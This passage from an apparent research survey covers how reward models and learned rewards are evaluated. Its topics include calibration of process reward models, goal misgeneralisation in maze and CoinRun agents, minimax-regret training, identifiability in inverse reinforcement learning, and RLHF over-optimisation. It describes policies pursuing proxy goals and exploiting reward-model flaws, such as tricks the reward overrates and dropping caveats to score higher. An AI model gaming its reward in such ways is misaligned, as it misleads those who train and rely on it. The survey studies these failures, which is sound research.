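*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the tendency of these scores to be too high to limited training data and to the fact that the probability of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Suppose a strong language model would finish a given solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. If a process reward model trained on the strong model's attempts predicts 85%, its score is 5 points too high for the strong model and 55 points too high for the weak one.

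Their method uses an ensemble of reward predictors. A separate network learns how to weight the members for each partial solution, based on how well they fit data left out of their training. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−score / β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards members with lower scores. If two equally weighted members give scores of 80% and 40%, their mean is 60%, and with β = 0.4 the shift lowers it to 51%. The researchers call the final weights a Bayesian belief, but this last step relies on a built-in assumption that the scores are too high, rather than on ordinary learning from data. It would make an underconfident ensemble worse.

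Compared with a standard process reward model, the method lowered the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173 on four benchmarks that combine images and text. Using the method instead of the standard model to pick the best of 16 answers raised average accuracy from 54.96% to 56.50%.

Better calibration wasn't necessary for better choices in the same experiment. Two rival methods had an average ECE of about 0.286, higher than the standard model's, and a higher Brier score, but they picked correct answers slightly more often, in 55.65% and 55.58% of cases. These gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they fit the earlier counterexample, since picking the highest-scoring answer depends only on the order of the scores.

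### A judge tracked during training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured whether a reward model stays calibrated while a policy trains on it, which a fixed test set can't show. Their reward model is a language model that estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers written by other language models, then froze it and used its probabilities as the reward for training a much smaller language model. They checked each of the 25,600 answers produced during a training run against an answer key, but didn't use the results in training.

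For comparison, they repeated the run with a judge that was built on the same language model and calibrated on the same answers but took its probabilities from ordinary next-word predictions.

| | Specially trained judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the 25,600 answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
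| Trained model's accuracy on new problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Both judges were slightly too pessimistic, and the gap for the specially trained one barely changed over the 100 training steps. This is good evidence that calibration can persist under moderate optimisation. However, there was only one run per judge, on mathematics alone, and the researchers were testing their own company's model.

Halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the training result. Accuracy started at 72.2% and rose with both judges, and the 1.3-point difference between them is within the margin of error. This is partly because the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for other answers to the same problem, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. For example, rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 have the same effect as 0.7 and 0.3. Also, in 57% of the groups of answers,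 the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so the judges had almost nothing useful to distinguish.

Calibration got worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the small model usually failed. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17, and its ECE rose to 0.11. It was still good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A judge can therefore look cautious on a broad set of problems but be overconfident on the hard ones, where deciding when to ask for help matters most.

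Which model had the better Brier score also depended on the kind of prediction. On a benchmark of answers marked right or wrong, the judge scored 0.184 and a conventional reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 0.217 (lower is better). On RM-Bench, which consists of preference pairs, the conventional model did much better, with 0.079 against the judge's 0.160. An evaluator can't assume that a model whose probabilities are reliable for correctness is also reliable for preferences, or the reverse.

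Before calibration, the judge gave a probability above 90% to 224 answers in a test of general knowledge, and 94% of them were correct. It did the same for 487 answers to programming problems, but only 74% of those were correct. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of 0.1, using the general knowledge answers without asking gives an average loss of 0.06, which is less than the loss from asking, while using the programming answers gives 0.26. Calibrating on mathematics still left an ECE of 0.142 on programming, but 100 labelled programming answers lowered it to 0.090.

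## Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

Only some reward learning metrics still help predict what a system will do after its deployment environment changes. A judge calibrated on mathematics was still poorly calibrated on programming, and average regret, worst-case regret and Bayes risk depend just as much on the situations they cover.

### A skilled policy with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and still ran skilfully to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The reward function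 was correct throughout, but reaching the cheese and reaching the corner required the same behaviour during training, so the training returns contained no evidence about which goal the mouse had learned.

A substitute like the corner is a *proxy goal*, and it can be hard to predict. In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer cared about lines but not if the designer cared about yellow things, and the training environment didn't distinguish between the two goals.

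A little variety in training sometimes prevents the problem. In CoinRun, a platform game whose coin is normally at the right-hand end, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, and the policy went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for a policy to find them anywhere. But in the maze, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over a fairly large region.

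### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a training criterion permits this failure. They call each version of the environment, such as a particular maze, a level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true reward. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true reward. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, but a maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because the mouse can run to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese.

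Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy goal can lose more than 0.5 in return in every distinguishing level. These levels make up 1% of training and 90% of deployment. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops at a policy whose score is within 0.02 of the best possible.

If the score is average return, that policy may always head for the corner. It loses nothing in 99% of training levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average shortfall is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In deployment its shortfall is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such a policy exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the tolerance. Scoring by average regret doesn't help, because it ranks policies in the same order as average return.

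If the score is worst-case regret over all mazes, the shortfall in deployment is at most 0.02. The policy can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in each maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes. Conversely, a policy that stays within 0.02 of the optimum under every mixture has a worst-case regret of at most 0.02.

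The first theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can score well on average return, but it doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Better optimisation also rules out more of these policies. If the corner-seeking policy loses 0.6 in each distinguishing level, its average return in training is 0.006 below the optimum, so training that gets closer to the optimum than that rules it out.

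A tail average can also detect this policy if the evaluator can estimate how large the shift might be. Deployment makes the distinguishing levels 90 times as common, so the relevant tail is the worst 1/90 of training levels. The policy's average regret over that tail is 0.01 × 0.6 × 90 = 0.54, the same as in deployment. But, as with rare disasters, this works only if the test includes some of the distinguishing levels.

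### Training on the mazes with the highest regret

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13 × 13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only chests earn reward, but keys are scarce in most training levels, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake does well there. In deployment there are ten keys and three chests, so such a mouse wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

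The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the policies on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mixture. Two other methods approximated minimax regret by choosing levels on which the current policy seemed to have high regret. Prioritised level replay keeps a stock of such levels and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also edits them slightly, for example by moving walls, to produce similar levels.

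With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the proxy goal until levels that distinguish it from the true goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods were reliable at 1%, and some were reliable at lower shares. When given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL was reliable in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000, because it copied and edited the rare levels until they were common in training.

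Longer ordinary training only partly substituted for regret-based training. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the mouse gradually stopped chasing the dish after 200 million steps, which is consistent with the first theorem. When the percentage was lower, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

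The way the maze is encoded also affects which goal the mouse learns. The researchers encoded the dish in six input channels and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Two policies with the same training regret can therefore pursue different goals because of a design choice that neither theorem covers.

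### When the search for high regret fails

Each regret-based method failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough, except ACCEL with exact best returns, which failed only when there were none. Prioritised level replay can't repeat a maze it has never encountered, and ACCEL's standard edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that did, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. Maps of performance by cheese position also showed some positions where a generally reliable mouse still missed the cheese.

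In the keys game, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret against the highest return that the training run had achieved on a level. The researchers also tried this comparator because nobody can compute the best return exactly outside such simple games. If the best policy opens three chests but no run has opened more than one, a policy that opens one has an estimated regret of 0 instead of 2, and the search moves on to other levels. The levels that matter have few chests, so lucky high returns are rare there. An inaccurate comparator can reverse a ranking by worst-case regret, and here it also directed training away from the levels the mouse needed.

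Maximin return fails for a simpler reason. In some mazes, walls block every route to the cheese, so all policies earn zero. Every policy therefore has a lowest return of zero, and maximin return ranks a good mouse no higher than one that ignores cheese. Regret in such a maze is also zero for every policy, so these mazes don't affect worst-case regret. Savage's subtraction was meant to provide this advantage.

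Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this by making the same methods search for low returns instead of high regret. In the corner game, about 50% to 80% of the mazes the methods selected were unsolvable, compared with 7% to 18% of randomly generated ones. The trained mice performed badly even with the cheese in its usual corner.

### If the policy can't see the level

The second theorem becomes weaker if a policy can't distinguish between levels. If the three columns in the shared example are three mazes that look identical to the system, the lowest worst-case regret is now 2, which the mixture of A and B achieves. If deployment contains only the first two mazes, policy A has no regret, but the mixture still has a regret of 2.

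For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a gap to the guarantee, equal to the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment. Here the gap is 2 − 0 = 2, so the guarantee allows the mixture's entire loss. Once the hardest case has fixed the maximum, minimax regret gives no incentive to do better in the easier mazes. The researchers suggest refining the rule so that it then reduces regret elsewhere.

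### What a reward learner lacks

Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the true reward is available in the rare levels. When the search moves the cheese, the mouse still earns a point for finding it and nothing for reaching the corner. The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

A reward learner infers the reward from people, and its data may come only from mazes with the cheese in the corner. If it concludes that people want the mouse to reach the corner, a mouse that always goes there and ignores the cheese has zero regret under the *learned* reward in every maze. Searching for mazes with high regret won't reveal the mistake, and minimax regret can't correct it, because the mistake is in the reward function used to calculate regret.

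The other assumption is that the stated level space includes every level the agent will face in deployment. If it contains every position of the cheese but no poisoned cheese, the guarantee doesn't apply to a maze with poisoned cheese. Because of these two assumptions, worst-case regret predicts behaviour after a shift only when someone has described the possible situations and knows what people would want in each.

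On a benchmark, the evaluator knows the true reward, so they can move the cheese, retrain a policy on the learned reward and measure its regret for each kind of maze. The largest of these regrets is much more informative about deployment than an average over the training mixture.

Outside benchmarks, an evaluator can look for mazes where two reward functions that both fit the data lead to different behaviour, and ask a person what to do there. One demonstration with the cheese away from the corner may distinguish a reward for reaching the cheese from a reward for reaching the corner, which a thousand demonstrations with the cheese in the corner can't do. To plan such questions, the evaluator needs to know which reward functions the existing data can't distinguish.

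### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine whether a reward function learned from unlimited demonstrations can predict behaviour in a changed environment. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if several candidates predict exactly the same behaviour. Whether they do depends on the behavioural model, a rule that turns each reward function into a policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats the environment's dynamics as part of this model, which makes it easier to study the effect of changing them.

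Skalse and Abate proved that, under the two standard models of noisy behaviour, demonstrations determine the reward function up to potential shaping and changes that keep every action's average reward the same. STARC's first step removes exactly these differences. If the behavioural model is right and the environment and discount factor stay the same, the ambiguity is therefore harmless, and the STARC distance between any two remaining candidates is zero.

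A person who always acts optimally reveals less about their reward function. Skalse and Abate allow the data to include every optimal action in each state, but even then the candidate reward functions agree only on which policies are optimal. This is enough to reproduce the best behaviour in the same environment, but not to determine which of two imperfect policies is better, except in special cases.

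### When a small change makes it harmful

The guarantee disappears if the transition probabilities change in even one state. Skalse and Abate proved that, whatever the true reward and however small the change, the candidates then include pairs of rewards at the maximum STARC distance in the new environment. The two rewards in such a pair rank policies in opposite orders.

The earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes shows why. If the learned reward is 1,000 too high for one outcome and 1,000 too low for the other, changing the odds to 51–49 produces an average error of 510 − 490 = 20. This error outweighs the true reward if everything else at stake is worth about 1 point.

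Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose shaping adds 900 for entering a state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later subtraction is worth 900, so the two cancel. With a factor of 0.89, it is worth only 890, so every visit adds a spurious 10 points.

These examples depend on huge hidden rewards. If the errors for the two outcomes can't exceed 10 points, the shift to 51–49 produces an average error of at most 0.2. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward learned in one environment works almost as well in another whose dynamics are similar enough, assuming noisy experts and bounded rewards that depend only on the state and action. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, which puts no limit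 on the size of rewards. A claim that a learned reward will transfer therefore needs limits on both how much the dynamics may change and how large the undetected part of the reward may be.

### Learning from more than one environment

Demonstrations from two environments can remove the ambiguity about the reward, because a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one may affect it in the other. Earlier work gave a yes-or-no test for whether two environments differ enough to do this, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing the test isn't sufficient when the data are finite.

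Their example has two states, and the true reward is 1 for each step spent in the second state. In the first training environment, actions have no effect on where the system goes. In the second environment, they have a tiny effect, and only in one state. An expert in either environment behaves almost randomly, so a reward function with the sign flipped fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the true one. The pair of environments still passes the yes-or-no test.

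In a third environment, the system can choose to stay in the second state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal odds of starting in either state, the best policy has a return of 9.5. A policy that optimises the flipped reward leaves the second state whenever it can and has a return of 5.

The researchers replace the test with an angle θ that measures how much the undetectable reward changes differ between the two environments. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the regret from using that reward in any new environment is at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ/2). Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound. The constant is very large for the usual model of noisy experts. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of its factors is 4¹², or about 17 million. Like EPIC's bound, the formula is more useful for showing what reduces regret than for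 predicting its size. In a grid world where the wind blew from a different direction for each expert, stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned reward then worked better under a new wind.

### Recent transfer experiments

A common way to test transfer is to change one thing about the environment and see how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) added wind to a simulated moon landing, and the policy still landed well. This suggests that the learned reward transfers to windy conditions, but a single changed environment can't establish how it would do in others.

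In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter test. Their methods learned from 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states. The score was the largest shortfall under the true reward across 1,000 unseen environments. The ten training environments were either about equally different from one another or a mixture of similar and unusual ones.

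| Largest shortfall × 100 | Equally different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments where the estimate seems worst | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When demonstrations came from a single environment, a learned reward transferred worse than a policy copied from the demonstrations, even though better transfer is a standard argument for learning rewards. The learned reward transferred better only when demonstrations came from several environments. Choosing environments for what they would reveal about the reward worked better than choosing those where the current reward estimate was expected to do worst.

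More demonstrations can't always fix a bad result. Villin and colleagues split their bound on the shortfall into a part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and a part that stays the same, because it comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals. An evaluator can estimate which part is larger by doubling the number of demonstrations and checking whether the worst shortfall falls.

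In a separate test with 100 mazes, choosing informative mazes worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose unsolvable mazes, the kind that ruined training by maximin return. Such a maze can be useless for comparing policies but still help in learning the reward, because if the expert can't reach any goal and wanders at random, that is evidence that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

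*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) studied transfer with simulated walking, running and swimming bodies. Its method is trained on each kind of dynamics and each goal, then tested on new pairings of the two. It reached between 93% and 97% of the expert's return in the new pairings, but it had also been given 20% of the states from one expert run in each. On the running task, its score fell from 95% to 53% when it was given 10% of the states, to 27% with 5% and to 4% with none. The three rival methods also scored about zero without any such data. A transfer score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how much data from the new situation the method was given.

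The same method also controlled a simulated robot arm that had to feed people, give them drinks and scratch their itches, in new combinations of task and obstacles. It achieved 70% of the expert's return and succeeded in 62% of attempts, while the best rival achieved 61% of the return but succeeded in only 31% of attempts. Methods with modestly different average returns can therefore differ twofold in how often the robot completes the task.

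## Predicting behaviour after a reward model is optimised

A learned reward can also fail when the environment stays the same, because training a policy on it changes the behaviour it has to score. Most evidence about this optimisation shift comes from language models, where the language model is the policy and the reward model scores its answers to prompts. Optimising a language model takes a lot of compute, so evaluators would like a less compute-intensive test of the reward model that predicts how good the optimised model's answers will be.

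### How optimisation leaves the test data behind

The usual test is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Random guessing gives 50%. A reward model can have high accuracy on one distribution of prompts and answer pairs and low accuracy on another. Every pair in the test counts equally, so misranking a disastrous answer lowers accuracy no more than misranking two almost identical answers.

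There are two common ways to optimise a reward model. Best-of-N leaves the language model alone, samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that is best under this penalty:

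π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( R̂(y) / β )

where y is an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers contains a trick that the reward model overrates by 1 point, that all other answers have equal scores, and that β is 0.1. The exponential multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the best policy uses it in 69% of its answers. A test on 1,000 pairs from the starting model has only an 18% chance of containing even one such answer.

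*Over-optimisation* is when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Ensembles of reward models reduce it, but they don't help with errors that all the models share.

### What accuracy predicted in 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts regret. They needed a true reward that they could compute, so they trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random, and used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. This gave 90 pairs of a true and a learned reward. For each pair they optimised a language model on both rewards with the same settings and computed

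Share of gain = ( J(π; R) − J(π₀; R) ) / ( J(π*; R) − J(π₀; R) )

Here π is the policy trained on the learned reward and π* is the policy trained on the true reward. One minus this share is a normalised regret, although π* may not be optimal.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a drift penalty. Both numbers are probably less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, since the pairs come from only ten reward models. The design may also overstate how well accuracy predicts this measure. Flipping labels at random spreads the errors over all kinds of answers, whereas a real reward model may make most of its errors on one kind, such as long answers.

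Calibration predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy did. On test sets with five answers per prompt, expected calibration error had a rank correlation with the outcome of only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy. This fits the earlier counterexamples, in which an overconfident model still picked the right answer. Using five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly.

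Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. Measured from the average, the expected true reward of an answer is then its score times

d = σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ²)

where σ_R and σ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the noise. They solved for the link with accuracy numerically, but a standard result for bell curves gives it exactly:

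Accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π, with π here the number 3.14…

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to d = 0.5, so half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. That share is 0.90 at 90% accuracy and 0.21 at 65%. In this model, which assumes independent bell-curve noise, more optimisation never lowers the true reward, but in the experiments it sometimes did. With one of the ten reward models as the true reward, best-of-N caused almost no decline. With another, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly every learned reward, even though the accuracies were similar. Something other than independent bell-curve noise must have caused the decline, and it didn't show up in the accuracies.

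In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the preferences of each of nine leading reward models. People then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models' answers, without knowing which model wrote them. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the ratings based on these votes. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models were almost uncorrelated with the ratings, and scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with them.

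Frick and colleagues' benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model's accuracy by its weakest categories of prompts instead of its average. This is some evidence for worst-case criteria, and they suggest that a language model can exploit any weak domain during training.

The evidence for that is weak, though. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, so the improvement from 0.77 could easily be chance. The outcomes were also close together, with ratings from 1172 to 1216. At that gap, the best model wins about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the untrained one.

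The training method also matters. The paper used direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of answers. Before this training, the language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model picked the best one, and the language model learned to prefer it to another chosen at random. The reward model therefore never scored anything the language model wrote after training began, so the kind of exploitation the paper describes had little chance to develop.

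### A good reward model for selection can be a poor one for training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more reward models and compared both kinds of optimisation. It scores reward models mostly by how often they pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions when each reward model chose the best of 16 answers. These models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among nine leading ones.

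The results were different when Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They ran PPO with 17 reward models on a language model that started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by direct preference optimisation. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. These came from a different line of language models than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a top reward model to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

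Part of the explanation may be that training is slow when the reward model's scores are closely bunched, as Razin and colleagues found. They measure the spread of the scores by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the language model's own answers to a prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 8 therefore doubles this minimum time.

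They tested this with reward models that had learned from different mixtures of answers, after putting all the scores on a common scale. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
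| Trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated positively with reward variance (0.83), but negatively with accuracy on the policy's own answers (−0.28) and on other answers (−0.51). The average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation (0.94). The negative correlations don't establish a general result, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be perfectly accurate but slow to increase true reward.

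Over longer training, accuracy matters more. The true reward levelled off sooner when training used a learned reward than when it used the true reward, and could start to fall. In another experiment, the reward model with the largest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. For best-of-N, variance is irrelevant because selection depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible one.

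These results seem to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding of no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on answers from the language model that it would later optimise. The difference probably comes from how the reward models were made. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which lowers accuracy on every language model's answers, so any test set will do. Training reward models on different answers can raise accuracy on one language model's answers and lower it on another's, as the table shows, so an evaluator who tests on answers from a different language model can pick the worse reward model. Real reward models differ in their training data, so the second case is closer to practice.

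### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many recent reward models are language models that write out their reasons before they give a verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of these judges with almost the same accuracy:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on human preferences from PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% |
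| Right verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Result of training a policy on it | Kept improving | Collapsed |

PPE is a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so neither the accuracy measured beforehand nor the reward curve during training indicated a problem.

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge compares a kind answer with a clinical one. The kind answer is better, but the judge prefers it because it has bullet points. A benchmark would count this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on this judge may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

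To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. The *fidelity score* is the share of pairs for which the judge gave both the right verdict and matching reasons. Across the reward models they tested, the fidelity score's correlation with the average performance of the trained policies was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

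Most of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published HelpSteer3 figures for the other six give a correlation of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy therefore ranked the working judges almost as well, and fidelity's advantage was in identifying the judge that failed. An evaluator would care most about detecting such a failure, but this is a single case. Fidelity is also an imperfect guide among the others. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained on it did about as well as before, averaging 59.4 against 59.1.

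The method has other weaknesses. The same language model writes the reference reasons and does the checking, and a judge may have good reasons that differ from the reference. The reasons a judge writes down may also not be what produced its verdict. Still, the comparison is a clear case where choosing a reward model by accuracy alone fails.

### Accuracy on other people's preferences

Accuracy on one set of preferences may not predict accuracy on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) studied *weak-to-strong* reward models, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained the models on one dataset of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others of the same kind, with different prompts and annotators.

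The large model often beat its small teacher on the original dataset but lost much of that advantage on other datasets. In one case, it led by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness data it had learned from and by 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Another method did very well on its own harmlessness data but fell 0.39 points below the teacher on a different dataset. One method did the opposite, gaining 9.95 points on a new helpfulness dataset but losing 15.67 on the original. The paper's own method, which keeps the large model's internal representations close to where they were before training, was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it too sometimes did worse than the teacher on new data.

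Le and colleagues didn't optimise a policy on these reward models, so their results concern only deployment shift. The results still suggest that an evaluator should report accuracy on each dataset separately, including the worst, because an average over familiar data hides the failures.

The people whose preferences count may also differ from the annotators. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both answers are good by general standards but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best reward model they tested picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. They report that accuracy on these pairs is a better predictor of the quality of personalised answers after best-of-N and PPO than accuracy on earlier benchmarks for personal preferences. This is another reason to choose test pairs that differ in the quality the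 optimised system should have.

### Length corrections that pass the test

Reward models often favour long answers, and many researchers have tried to correct this. They usually test a correction by checking whether the corrected scores still correlate with length on a test set. Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can pass this check but fail once someone optimises the corrected reward.

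One published correction for length bias fits a curve to the relation between answer length and score and subtracts it. When re-examined on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it lowered the average size of the correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four leading reward models now favoured *shorter* answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original, whichever direction the original had. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. Some best-of-N results improved, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

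In a second experiment they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token it wrote. With the strongest penalty:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

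The penalty shortened the answers. It also made the language model more confident and much less factually accurate, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A plausible explanation is that dropping caveats shortens an answer and also raises its score, because reward models tend to give confident language higher scores. Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction suppresses one bias and optimisation then exploits another.

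They also proved that no score computed only on the test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overshoots, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same and changes only the starting language model. Suppose one language model's short answers are concise, while another's leave out important caveats. Selecting answers with the same corrected reward gives good answers from the first model and overconfident ones from the second. If the test set contains answers from neither model, every score on it is the same in both cases.

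They propose optimising the corrected reward, by best-of-N or a short training run, and then measuring the change in true reward and in other features such as confidence and flattery. They recommend doing this with at least two starting models. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to confirm that a correction had succeeded by this standard.

This result is a reason to measure the return of the optimised policy rather than rely on any test of the reward model alone. But this measurement is the train-and-watch test again, with the same drawbacks, and it detects only changes in features that the evaluator thought to measure.

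### Calibration among the highest-scoring answers

Best-of-N is simple enough for an exact account of which answers matter. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the quantile u of an answer's score, so that u = 0.99 means that the answer outscores 99% of the language model's answers to that prompt. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at that quantile. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

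V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

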